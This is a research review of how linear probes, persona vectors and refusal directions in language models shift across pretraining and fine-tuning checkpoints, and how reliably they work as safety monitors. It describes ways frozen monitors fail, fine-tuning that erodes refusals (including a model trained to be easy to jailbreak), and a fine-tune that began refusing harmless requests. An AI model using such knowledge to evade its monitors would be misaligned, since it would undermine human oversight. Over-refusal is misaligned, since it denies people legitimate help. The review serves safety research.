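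Rotation can harm ranking more, although a moderate rotation does little damage. Tsatsos (2026) derives in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that, if the two groups form round clouds of equal spread, a frozen direction keeps a fraction cos θ of their separation after a rotation by θ. For groups two standard deviations apart, the best direction has an AUC of 0.92, a frozen direction 30 degrees away from it has 0.89, and one 80 degrees away has 0.60.

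Offsets of this kind occur in practice. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fitted a probe for harmful requests to the base version of Mistral 7B and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests. They applied the same probe and threshold to the instruction-tuned version. The share of harmless requests flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Duan counts a probe as stale if its AUC drops by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70, so this probe would not count as stale.

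An offset explained only part of the change in false positive rates. Shire and Kim examined 120 combinations of update, dataset and layer where the rate had clearly moved. The change in the average harmless score accounted for the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 32 of them, and adding the change in the spread of the scores raised this to 103. A bell curve shows why spread matters so much when the threshold is strict. If harmless scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. Raising the mean by 0.5 increases this to 3.4%, widening the spread by 30% increases it to 3.7%, and doing both increases it to 8.0%.

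How to repair a score depends on why its accuracy fell. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) constructed scores with known faults. Adding only an offset lowered accuracy at the old threshold from 0.735 to 0.550 and left AUC unchanged. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large offset, but only 17 to 37% of the loss when the signal had weakened.

Resetting the threshold suits a probe that classifies requests. Whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the checkpoint, so a set of harmless requests can serve as a fixed reference, but there is no such reference for a trait of the model. If the scores on 100 ordinary questions all rise along an evil direction, the developer can't reset the scale by assuming that the model is as benign on those questions as before, because the rise may mean that it has become less benign. The developer can only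 find out by measuring the model's behaviour, which is why Nghiem and colleagues fitted their monitor to measured misalignment rates. That calibration holds only for similar training runs. When they applied the monitor to models trained by full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, its AUC stayed at 0.92 or above, but it missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints.

Refitting the probe at each checkpoint does not make levels comparable either. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour persists, and refitting is reasonable if the aim is to keep separating the labelled examples. But an ordinary logistic probe fitted to equal numbers of positive and negative examples gives them an average probability of 0.5 at every checkpoint. If all the examples move towards the trait, the new fit adjusts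 for the movement and the average does not change.

### Choices that affect the measurement

The developer can run fixed text through every checkpoint or let each checkpoint write its own answers. With fixed text, any difference in the activations comes from the weights. With the model's own answers, it may also come from the text: a model that starts writing cruel answers will show a higher cruelty score partly because it is reading cruel words. Having the original checkpoint read the later checkpoint's answers separates the two effects. If y₀ and yₖ are the answers written at the two checkpoints, then

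hₖ(yₖ) − h₀(y₀) = [hₖ(yₖ) − h₀(yₖ)] + [h₀(yₖ) − h₀(y₀)]

Suppose the projection of the whole difference is +3.0, and the original model's projection rises by 2.4 when it reads the new answers instead of its own. The change in weights then accounts for only 0.6. Measurements of rotation have the same problem. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from answers that each checkpoint wrote itself, so some of the angle between two checkpoints' vectors may reflect a change in the answers.

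Neutral prompts, such as those of Nghiem and colleagues, measure a model's state when nothing in the prompt elicits the trait. They can miss a trait that appears only in certain situations, and averaging across prompts dilutes it further. If five of 115 prompts moved by 10 units and the rest stayed still, the average would move by only 0.43. Prompts that elicit the trait are more sensitive to it, but they also measure how well the model follows instructions. A model told to be rude may score higher on rudeness after training only because it follows its system prompt more closely.

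The token position can reverse the result. When Shire and Kim moved a probe from Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, false positives more than doubled if they averaged activations over the user's tokens, but fell by at least half if they used the last token of the chat template. The last-token analysis also used a newly chosen layer and probe setting, and the two models' templates differ, so the token position may not be the only cause. A change of template can also distort comparisons between a base model and a chat model, because the later checkpoint then receives different text.

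The choice of layer matters more for some models than for others. Nghiem and colleagues tried four layers in each model, and their monitor's AUC varied by only about 0.01 in Llama and Gemma, but by more in Mistral and Qwen. Shire and Kim found that, from one version of the Mistral 7B base model to the next, the false-positive rate barely changed at their chosen layer (1.01 times the old rate) but nearly tripled at another. A developer who sees all the checkpoints first can therefore pick a layer that shows movement even when others show little, so the layer should be chosen using only the original checkpoint.

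Researchers often divide projections by the norm, or length, of the activation, and the result depends on which norm they use. Nghiem and colleagues divide by the norm of the average activation before fine-tuning. This puts different models on one scale, which they need because the norms vary about 80-fold between models, but it does not remove growth during training. Dividing by the norm at each checkpoint removes that growth. In the worked example, hₖ is exactly 1.5 times h₀. Dividing both projections by the original norm of 2.24 leaves a rise of 0.45 along the frozen direction, while dividing each by the norm of its own activation gives 0.89 at both checkpoints.

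The second result can be defended, because the later layers of models such as Llama and Qwen normalise activations before using them, so uniform growth may have little effect. But dividing by the current norm can also change the score when the projection has not changed. If an activation changes from (3, 4) to (3, 9), its projection on (1, 0) is still 3, but the divided score falls from 0.60 to 0.32 because the other coordinate has grown. Reporting the raw projection and the norm alongside the divided score makes such cases visible.

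### How to read a cosine

Researchers usually report rotation as the cosine between the old and new directions. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives that the cosine between random directions in m dimensions has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/m, so chance cosines are tiny when m is large. When Shire and Kim drew 10,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions for each probe, only 2.5% had a cosine above 0.035 in absolute value. But a cosine larger than chance shows only that two directions have something in common, since even a cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees.

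A long shift can also produce a large displacement along a direction even when its cosine with that direction is small. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25 steps on a safety dataset and measured the average shift of harmless requests. The shift's cosine with the probe's direction was only 0.041, but its length was 51 units, with each coordinate measured in standard deviations, so the requests moved about 2.1 units along that direction. After 25 steps on a general instruction dataset, the cosine was −0.001 and the length was 29, so the requests moved about −0.04 units. The share of harmful requests that the probe detected at its old threshold rose by 27 percentage points in the safety run and by 4 in the other.

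Residual streams contain a few coordinates with very large values, which can largely determine the cosine between two directions. The vectors (20, 1, 0) and (20, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.998, although they agree only in their first coordinate. If that coordinate typically varies 20 times as much as the others, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.5. Tsatsos compared a base model with a successor using eight overlapping subsets of the same prompts. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the raw cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99. Dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations gave a stable average of 0.82. Both models need the same divisors because otherwise the two directions are in slightly different coordinates. In this case, though, using separate divisors changed the cosines by at most 0.013 at the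 chosen layers.

Even two extractions at a single checkpoint disagree, because each averages over a limited sample. Varshney gives a formula for the expected agreement. Let n be the number of examples per group, m the number of dimensions, and ρ the distance between the group means divided by the standard deviation within a group along one dimension. Split the examples in half and extract the direction from each half. Both estimates contain the true difference, with squared length ρ² in these units, plus independent noise with squared length 4m/n. Their dot product averages ρ², since the noise cancels, while each has an average squared length of ρ² + 4m/n. The expected cosine is therefore about

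ρ² / (ρ² + 4m/n) = 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/m

With 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests in a small Qwen model, κ was between 180 and 627, and the measured agreement was between 0.979 and 0.994. For a subtler trait, with 150 examples per group and means only 0.16 standard deviations apart per dimension, κ would be about 4 and the expected cosine would be 0.5, so two extractions of an unchanged direction would appear to be 60 degrees apart.

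A cosine between checkpoints is evidence of rotation only if it is lower than the cosine between two extractions at the same checkpoint. Varshney recommends measuring this same-checkpoint agreement in the later model, whose activations may be noisier. When he stored a model's weights at 4-bit precision, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.965 with the original. Two half-sample extractions within the 4-bit model had an average cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Since 0.965 is more than two standard deviations below 0.980, he concluded that the direction had rotated. At 8-bit precision the cosine with the original was 0.9999, and he reported that he detected no movement, not that the direction had stayed the same.

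Splitting the examples does not measure the effect of prompt wording. Nghiem and colleagues re-extracted their trait directions from the same model using three of the five system prompts on each side. The new directions had an average cosine of 0.94 with the originals, but the lowest was 0.68, for power-seeking in Llama. The original directions also used those prompts, so directions from independent sets would probably agree less. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased all the prompts, the average fell to 0.88. The monitor still ranked checkpoints almost as well, with an AUC of 0.984 instead of 0.989, but its scores shifted, so at the old threshold it missed 8.8% of dangerous checkpoints instead of 1.8%.

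It also helps to compare the direction with those for other traits. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports that in a speech model, anger directions extracted from two separate groups of speakers had a cosine of 0.65, while the anger direction from one group and the surprise direction from the other had a cosine of 0.60. The 0.65 alone is therefore not good evidence of a distinct anger direction. Tsatsos applied a similar check to rotation by building 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". In the distilled models, these rotated about as much as the safety direction, so the safety direction's rotation was not evidence of a change specific to safety.

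Even a well-measured cosine between two directions does not determine whether they have the same effect on a model. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extracted steering vectors for 36 behaviours using seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in clearly different directions, yet they steered the model about equally well. *Many Biases, One Circuit* reports similar directions with different effects. The offset from fine-tuning had a cosine of 0.64 with the offset from placing eight turns of dialogue before the prompt, but adding the fine-tuning offset made the base model give in to cues 87% of the time, compared with 53% for the dialogue offset.

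## Persona directions through pretraining and post-training

Pretraining changes a model far more than fine-tuning does, so it is a hard test of whether a persona direction lasts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour through the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B, then tested vectors from pretraining checkpoints on the finished chat model. They conclude that persona vectors form very early and still work after post-training. Their detailed results support early formation for three of the four traits, but the earliest vectors work much less well after post-training than that conclusion implies.

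### Extracting a persona from a base model

A base model, which has only had pretraining, continues text instead of following instructions, so the team replaced the usual system prompts with descriptions of a character named Alex. For humour, one description makes Alex a compulsive joker and another makes him serious by nature. Each leads into an unfinished sentence, such as "If Alex was asked to explain how a computer works", which the model completes. The usual judge then scores each continuation out of 100 for trait and coherence, and the usual filter applies a pass mark of 50 to both scores.

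The team did this at 17 checkpoints between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens, most of them early. To test a vector, they steered a model on 20 neutral prompts, sampled ten continuations of each and recorded how much the average trait score rose. On base models, the steering strength was 0.5 times the steered model's average activation length for three traits and 0.3 times for humour. Scaling to this length matters because the length varies greatly during early pretraining.

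As a control, they steered with random vectors and with vectors computed after shuffling the trait labels, all at the same strength. These left the scores near zero or lowered them. The real vectors had effects three to ten times as large, so the effect depends on the contrast between the two sets of texts. But an evil vector could still partly represent violent subject matter. At 21 billion tokens, for instance, steering turned a bland sentence about business competitors into one claiming that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them".

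The judge is another source of error. One prompt has Alex assess an over-optimistic plan, and the steered continuation adds that people had told him he had great potential. Alex flatters nobody in this text, but the judge scored it 77 for sycophancy. Human raters agreed with the judge about 91% of the time, but only on pairs in which the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70, so the check gives little evidence about scores in between.

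### When each trait appears

At 4.2 billion tokens, the model's text was too incoherent to yield a vector for any trait. By 12.6 billion tokens, which the team counts as within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness each steered the checkpoint they came from. A humour vector could first be extracted at 21 billion tokens, but humour failed the filter again at 38 billion, and its vector had a consistently significant effect only from about 3 trillion. The table shows how much the earliest vector and the vector from the end of pretraining each raised the trait score, in points out of 100.

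| Trait | Earliest vector, on its own checkpoint | Final base vector, on its own checkpoint | Earliest vector, on the chat model | Final base vector, on the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 9.7 | 16.5 | 0.1 | 11.3 |
| Sycophantic | 12.1 | 16.2 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Impolite | 16.9 | 38.1 | 0.8 | 9.6 |
| Humorous | 1.2 | 5.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The team suggests that evil emerges early because it is simple and common online, whereas humour needs skills that the base model is still acquiring. That is plausible, but the team also steered more weakly with the humour vectors, and at a different layer. The effects are also noisy. Sycophancy vectors raised scores by 42 points at 415 billion tokens and by 14 at 3 trillion, but had no significant effect at four earlier checkpoints where extraction had succeeded.

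The share of continuations that pass the filter generally rises during pretraining, but vectors from checkpoints with low pass rates can steer as well as later ones. The directions formed by 0.22% at the latest, and they may have existed earlier in a model that could not yet write the fluent text needed to extract them.

She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, found a far later onset. In CrystalCoder, an open model with public checkpoints, steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, although the model could express anger on request before that. Anger and fear became steerable before sadness, surprise and disgust. The methods differ in ways that could affect the result. She and colleagues used the direction of greatest variance among the activation differences instead of the mean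 difference, lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint on chat data, and applied the same multiplier at every checkpoint without scaling it to the activations. The 0.22% and 68% figures are therefore specific to the trait, model and method used in each case.

### How a vector can turn 73 degrees and still steer

The persona vectors kept changing direction after they first appeared. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that the earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Vectors from neighbouring checkpoints were very similar, and most of the change happened early.

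An early vector can still steer at such an angle because part of it points along the final direction. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the final direction has a component of 0.3 along that direction and 0.95 at right angles to it. Added at a strength of 0.55, it moves the activation by 0.165 along the final direction. A random vector of the same length in 4,096 dimensions, added at the same strength, would typically move it by about 0.009. If the rest of the early vector has no effect on later layers, adding it is equivalent to adding the final vector at a lower strength.

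Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a reason to expect later layers to ignore a good deal. For small pushes, adding v to an activation changes the model's output by approximately Jv, where the matrix J holds the sensitivity of each output to each coordinate of the activation. If Jw = 0 for some other vector w, then

J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv

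so v and v + w steer identically, whatever the angle between them. For example, if later layers respond only to the first of two coordinates, (1, 0) and (1, 3) have the same effect, although their cosine is 0.32.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared vectors from two extraction methods in two small models. The cosines between the vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet steering with them produced trait scores that differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This result is weaker support than the algebra, because two vectors that both steer poorly would also produce similar scores.

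If the earliest vector acts as a weaker dose of the final base vector, it should have roughly 30% of that vector's effect on the chat model. It has 66% of the effect for sycophancy and less than 1% for evil. The sycophancy result may be higher because other parts of the early vector also promote sycophancy, or because its cosine was above 0.3, since this trait's vectors moved least during pretraining. The evil result could mean that a chat model needs some minimum amount of steering before it writes anything malicious.

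The earliest vector therefore has a useful effect on the finished chat model only for sycophancy. The shift for evil is statistically significant but only a tenth of a point. For impoliteness, no vector from the first 1.25 trillion tokens has a significant effect, and the first that does comes from about halfway through pretraining.

A low cosine is weak evidence that two vectors represent different traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil vectors from the final base checkpoint using descriptions of Alex, short dialogues and stories. The cosines between these three vectors were all below 0.5, so changing the prompts turned the vector by more than 60 degrees without any training. Yet each vector raised evil scores by an average of 10 to 13 points across the three formats. Replacing the judge changed the vectors much less, leaving cosines of at least 0.93. Sampling noise may add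 to the angle at the earliest checkpoints, where fewer continuations pass the filter.

Monitoring projects activations onto a direction instead of adding the direction to them, so the parts of the direction that later layers ignore can greatly affect the score. Suppose the final direction is (1, 0) and the early one is (0.3, 0.95), and later layers again respond only to the first coordinate. Moving an activation one unit towards the trait raises its score on the early direction by 0.3. Moving it two units along the second coordinate, perhaps because the prompts have changed topic, raises the score by 1.9 without any increase in the trait. The early direction would steer the model correctly, but its score would mostly measure topic. Successful steering is therefore not evidence that scores along the two directions are comparable, or even that they rank texts in the same order.

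### Changes in meaning and changes in direction

The directions may turn partly because the content of the trait changes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had GPT-4o label the continuations used to compute each evil vector according to the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and harm for pleasure (sadism). The mix of the four was fairly stable overall, but the share of sadism grew early in pretraining. Among the sycophantic continuations, answers that avoid confronting a problematic view became rarer.

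An early evil vector may therefore underweight cruelty for its own sake. But the labels describe text generated by each checkpoint, so the change may be in what the model writes rather than in how it represents evil.

An earlier study, *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), found that feature directions moved even where their meaning appeared stable. Its method, SAE-Track, needs no persona prompts or judge. It trains a sparse autoencoder on one checkpoint's activations, uses the resulting weights to initialize the next checkpoint's autoencoder, and so on through training. Each feature keeps its number across the series, so researchers can compare its direction over time. The study applied SAE-Track to Pythia and GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

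Features that respond to a single token, such as "century", existed before training began, while features for concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually. Most feature directions changed little at first, then turned rapidly towards their final position and slowed. Many kept turning after the texts that activated the feature most strongly had come to share a stable meaning.

Starting each autoencoder from the previous one could create a false impression of convergence, so Xu and colleagues also ran the series in reverse from the last checkpoint and saw the same overall pattern. A feature with the same number may not be the same feature throughout, because features can merge or take on new roles, and two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features. The team also judged each feature's meaning by reading its strongest examples, which could hide changes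 in the weaker ones. Still, substantial rotation appeared with two very different methods, so the rotation of persona vectors is less likely to be only a product of the prompts.

The early token features also make it harder to tell when a persona first appears. An early checkpoint would not have to write fluent text if researchers had it read two contrasting sets of continuations written by a later checkpoint. But even a network with random weights responds differently to different words, so the two sets would yield a direction at step zero. Researchers would need to test whether that direction reflects more than wording before calling it a persona.

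### What post-training does to the vectors

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted new vectors after each stage of post-training, which helps to show whether rotation explains why the old vectors had less effect after preference training. The table gives the rise in trait score after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, in that order.

| Trait | Final base vector, held fixed | New vector from each stage |
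|---|---|---|
| Evil | 24.0 → 12.6 → 11.3 | 32.3 → 17.2 → 19.4 |
| Sycophantic | 9.8 → 7.7 → 7.1 | 41.5 → 26.1 → 20.1 |
| Impolite | 20.0 → 10.3 → 9.6 | 2.5 → 17.8 → 20.6 |
| Humorous | 6.4 → 3.2 → 1.2 | 23.3 → 11.0 → 8.6 |

For evil and humour, preference training roughly halved the effect of both the fixed vector and the new ones. Rotation away from the fixed vector cannot explain the new vectors' weaker effect, so the model had probably become harder to steer towards these traits. Both kinds of vector also had less effect on sycophancy. These results measure how the model responds to steering and don't show whether it was less evil without steering.

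Impoliteness does not follow this pattern. The new vector had almost no effect after supervised fine-tuning, which the team attributes to the polite example answers in that stage, but its effect rose during preference training. The fixed base vector still raised impoliteness by 20 points in the fine-tuned model. The two tests used different layers and strengths, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But the fine-tuned model could evidently still be steered to be impolite, so the new vector extracted from it may just have been a poor one.

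### The replication on Apertus

The team repeated the study on Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model whose first public checkpoint comes at 210 billion tokens, 1.4% of its pretraining. Vectors for evil and impoliteness already steered that checkpoint, and the directions rotated less afterwards than in Olmo, as expected from a later starting point. Sadism again became a larger part of evil, but the decline in evasive sycophancy did not recur.

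Evil vectors from early checkpoints barely worked on the Apertus chat model. Across all checkpoints, evil vectors raised the trait score by 0.03 to 9.2 points, and the one from the final base model raised it by only 4.5. The team applied the earliest vectors at 0.6 of the activation length and the later ones at 0.3, so the figures do not show a clean trend over pretraining. Impoliteness and sycophancy vectors transferred better, with those from the final base model adding 29 and 30 points respectively.

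The sycophancy results also show that steering can be an erratic measure of whether a direction has lasted. At the same layer and strength, vectors from three successive sampled checkpoints raised the chat model's score by 30.5, 0.2 and 16.8 points. The model's representation of sycophancy probably didn't vanish and return within that interval, but testing only the middle checkpoint would have led a developer to conclude that the direction does not transfer.

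### Where a persona direction comes from

Work on the default character of chat models also points to an origin in pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* defines an axis as the average activation of a chat model in its default role minus the average over many other roles. When the researchers added this axis from chat versions of Gemma and Llama to the corresponding base models, completions of sentences such as "My job is to" shifted towards helpful human occupations, including therapist and consultant. The association with being an AI seems to arise in post-training. In Gemma 2 27B, the main axes along which roles differ were also nearly identical in the base and chat models when both read the chat model's answers.

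A developer can therefore reasonably assume that some direction for a common trait exists before post-training starts, and can look for it without waiting for the model to misbehave. The same assumption cannot be made for every structure found in a chat model. Nadaf, for example, extracted his persona subspace from a post-trained model, and notes that this does not establish where the subspace came from.

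Even when a persona direction originates in pretraining, the vector extracted there may work poorly on later models. On the finished Olmo chat model, the final base vector had 58% of the effect of a newly extracted vector for evil, 35% for sycophancy and 13% for humour. Part of the gap may arise because the base vectors derive from descriptions of Alex, while the chat model answers in its own voice. Either way, a developer who wants to monitor a fine-tuning run has good reason to extract the vector from the run's starting checkpoint, using the chat format, and to test how well it measures the trait there.

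## The refusal direction during fine-tuning

Researchers have re-measured the refusal direction after further training more often than any other trait direction, partly because extracting it takes only a few hundred prompts and refusals are easy to count. Developers also have a practical reason to want a warning of lost refusals, since fine-tuning erodes them even when the data are harmless.

### Drift during instruction tuning

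*Anchoring Refusal Direction* tracked the refusal direction in three chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B) during ordinary instruction tuning. The researchers trained the models with LoRA for ten epochs on 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogues. At successive checkpoints, they extracted the direction again at every layer and computed its cosine with the original, which measures only rotation.

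The refusal direction turned throughout training in all three models, most of all in the first epoch. The drift tended to grow with depth in the two Llama models and was largest in the middle layers of Qwen2. The models also lost most of their refusals over the full run. The attack success rate, here the share of harmful prompts that the model answered without a stock refusal phrase, rose from 6% to 61% in Llama 2, from 6% to 71% in Llama 3 and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2.

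The researchers suggest that the early drift is sharp because the loss starts high, which makes the weight updates large. Large updates would probably turn many other directions quickly too, so the timing alone doesn't show that the drift is specific to refusal. Control directions unrelated to safety, like those of Tsatsos, would help to test whether it is.

### Holding the projections in place

To test whether the drift causes the loss of refusals, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss:

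total loss = ordinary loss + α · Σ |r·xₜ − r·x₀|

Here r is the original refusal direction, and x₀ and xₜ are a token's activations before training and at step t. The sum runs over all layers and all tokens of the example answer. If a token's projection onto r at one layer falls from 4.0 to 3.5, the change adds 0.5 to the sum and, with α = 0.1, 0.05 to the loss.

The penalty limits displacement along a frozen direction, and any effect on rotation is indirect. Let a be the gap between harmful and harmless requests along the original direction at a later checkpoint, and b the gap at right angles to it. The cosine between the new and old directions is then

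cos θ = a / √(a² + b²)

Keeping a at its original value helps keep the cosine high, but the direction can still turn if b grows. The cosine alone doesn't measure how much of the original distinction remains. Suppose the original gap was 3. The cosine is 0.71 if a falls to 1 and b grows to 1, which removes two thirds of the original distinction, but it is also 0.71 if a stays at 3 and b grows to 3, which removes none of it.

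The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The light penalty used an α of 0.1 or 0.2 throughout. The strong penalty used an α of 1 or 2 for a warm-up period, followed by ten epochs with no penalty.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 6.1 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2 | 71.3 | 69.1 |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8 | 62.7 | 36.3 |
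| Strong penalty during warm-up | 20.5 | 37.9 | 33.5 |
| Strong penalty during warm-up, plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.9 | 9.2 | 17.6 |

The penalty preserved many of the refusals, with almost no loss of the reasoning skills the training was meant to teach. Llama 2 scored 41.6% on the reasoning test before training, 66.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 66.4% after fine-tuning with the warm-up version. The penalty also reduced rotation in all three models, and the researchers conclude that drift is a key cause of the lost refusals.

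A penalty at every layer and token restrains the model's updates in general, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit is specific to refusal. Testing the same penalty on a random direction would show this. A strong penalty kept on throughout training also reduced what the models learned. In Llama 3, the light penalty reduced rotation but left attack success at 63%. SWAT, which doesn't use the refusal direction and shifts learning towards modules less tied to safety, brought the Llama 3 rate down to 31%, lower than the warm-up penalty did without safety examples. The best results in the table also depend on added safety data, which cut the Llama 2 rate to 35% without any penalty. Even if the refusal direction matters, the experiment can't show whether displacement or rotation affects refusals, because the penalty changed both.

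In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) measured displacement and rotation separately in Llama 3.1 8B, using a subspace of several refusal directions instead of one direction. They measured displacement by tracking how strongly harmful requests project onto the original subspace. They measured rotation by extracting the subspace again and taking one minus the average cosine of the angles between the old and new subspaces. They also trained with a penalty on movement inside the original subspace.

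| Checkpoint | Projection onto original subspace | Rotation | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 7% |
| No penalty, step 200 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 17% |
| No penalty, step 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 41% |
| Weak penalty, end of training | 0.86 | 0.15 | 17% |
| Strong penalty, end of training | 0.96 | 0.05 | 7% |

A short run without a penalty and a full run with a weak penalty ended with almost the same projection, rotation and attack success. Within this one model, the internal measures closely followed the loss of refusals, and step count alone can't explain the match. But projection and rotation changed together, so these results don't show that measuring rotation adds information beyond what the frozen subspace provides.

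### Rotation across public fine-tunes

A developer who downloads a fine-tuned model often has no intermediate checkpoints and can only compare it with the original. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) makes this comparison for 20 public models from four families, extracting one refusal direction per model at a fixed middle layer. Among eight relatives of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the cosine similarity between each model's direction and the instruct model's ranged from 0.18 to 1.00.

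The cosine was only weakly related to how much worse a model had become. Across the 12 smaller models the rank correlation was −0.23, where −1 would mean that a lower cosine always went with more degradation. Among the eight Llama models it was −0.45. The measure of degradation averaged scores for safety, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability, so a model that had only become worse at reasoning would count as degraded. Han and Takahashi also publish the safety scores separately. Ranking the models by lost safety alone gives stronger correlations, about −0.46 for all 12 and −0.83 for the eight Llama models.

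Even the figure of −0.83 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends largely on three models with cosines of 0.41 or below. One is the pretrained Llama model, which never had the instruct model's refusal training. The other two are fine-tunes, but their weights at the measured layer differ from the instruct model's by 18.3%, the same as the pretrained model's, so their developers probably started from the pretrained model. If so, these low cosines reflect the absence of the original refusal training and don't show that fine-tuning rotated an existing direction. The other five Llama models have cosines between 0.86 and 1.00, and five models are too few to establish a trend.

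Individual models show how the cosine can mislead:

- Sushi-Coder, a coding model based on Qwen3 1.7B, has a cosine of 0.97 but lost 13.5 points on safety.
- A function-calling model from the same family has a cosine of 0.71, and the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank to 41% of its original size. Its safety score nevertheless rose by 18.5 points. It had begun to refuse far too much, and its score for answering harmless requests fell by 29.7 points.
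- A version of Qwen3.5 27B trained to be easy to jailbreak has a cosine of 1.00. Its developer changed only layers 48 to 63, and the measurement was at layer 28, where nothing could have moved.

The function-calling model is a reason to interpret loss of separation, as well as rotation, with caution. Harmful and harmless requests can become harder to tell apart because the model accepts both or refuses both. Across the 12 smaller models, the remaining separation ranks the models by lost safety about as well as the cosine does, with a correlation of −0.43.

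The safety scores may miss some lost refusals because the test's system prompt told every model to refuse unsafe requests, and all three judge models agreed on only about 22% of the answers they graded. The cosine is also uncertain, since using a different layer or way of pooling tokens changed it by about 0.5 for several models. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can change the layer and token position where the refusal direction is found. In a comparison at one fixed layer, a change in the direction's location may therefore look like a rotation.

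The old direction can still be useful after a large rotation. Han and Takahashi built a weight patch from the instruct model's safety directions and applied it to the fine-tunes. The model with a cosine of 0.18 gained 6.5 points on the four-part average. As with the early persona vectors, a direction may still influence behaviour after it no longer matches the one a new extraction would give.

### Rotation when training adds refusals

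In the two studies that tracked training checkpoint by checkpoint, fine-tuning without a penalty rotated the refusal direction while refusals declined. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) covers the reverse case, which matters just as much for using the direction as a warning. The researchers used three methods to train the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse harmful requests: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and the preference method ORPO.

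Each fine-tuning method produced a refusal direction that differed from the pretrained model's and from those of the other methods. The models also became safer. In Llama, the attack success rate on the StrongREJECT test fell from 65.5% to 34.3% with plain fine-tuning, 6.7% with reasoning and 1.2% with ORPO. In all three models, the directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues infer that reasoning examples create a different kind of refusal mechanism. Another possibility is that when a model is trained to reason first, its refusal isn't yet determined at the end of the prompt, where researchers usually measure the direction.

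The training method also changed which parts of the network refusal depends on. The team replaced activations from a harmful request with those from a harmless one, one component at a time, and measured how far the model moved from refusing towards complying. In Llama, the largest effect after plain fine-tuning came from an attention head that worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it came from a feed-forward block in layer 31 that promoted refusal. After ORPO, the effect was spread over many feed-forward blocks. The cosine between two directions in the residual stream does not show these changes.

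The models already refused some prompts before this training. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the pretrained Qwen3 produced stock refusal phrases 17.2% of the time, Llama 6.0% and Gemma 0.4%. Pretrained models also withstood between 28% and 67% of the StrongREJECT attacks, although some of those attacks may have failed because the model rambled rather than refused. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Kissane and others showing that a refusal direction can be learned from a pretrained model.

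Du and colleagues found that the refusal directions from pretrained and post-trained models point different ways. The post-trained direction works in the pretrained model, but the pretrained direction works poorly in the post-trained model. By contrast, directions separating true from false statements stayed very similar and transferred well. Post-training therefore seems to rotate the refusal direction more than it rotates directions in general, and a direction extracted from a pretrained model is a poor choice for monitoring refusals in the chat model built from it.

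### Whether rotation can warn of lost refusals

On present evidence, rotation of the refusal direction is not a usable warning by itself, mainly because a cosine doesn't show whether refusal has increased or decreased. The direction rotated both when Nguyen and colleagues taught models to refuse and when the reasoning data in *Anchoring Refusal Direction* made models refuse less. Displacement along the original direction is the better candidate, provided that direction still separates harmful from harmless requests at the later checkpoint. Displacement has a sign, so if harmful requests move down the direction relative to harmless ones, the signal that used to accompany refusal has weakened.

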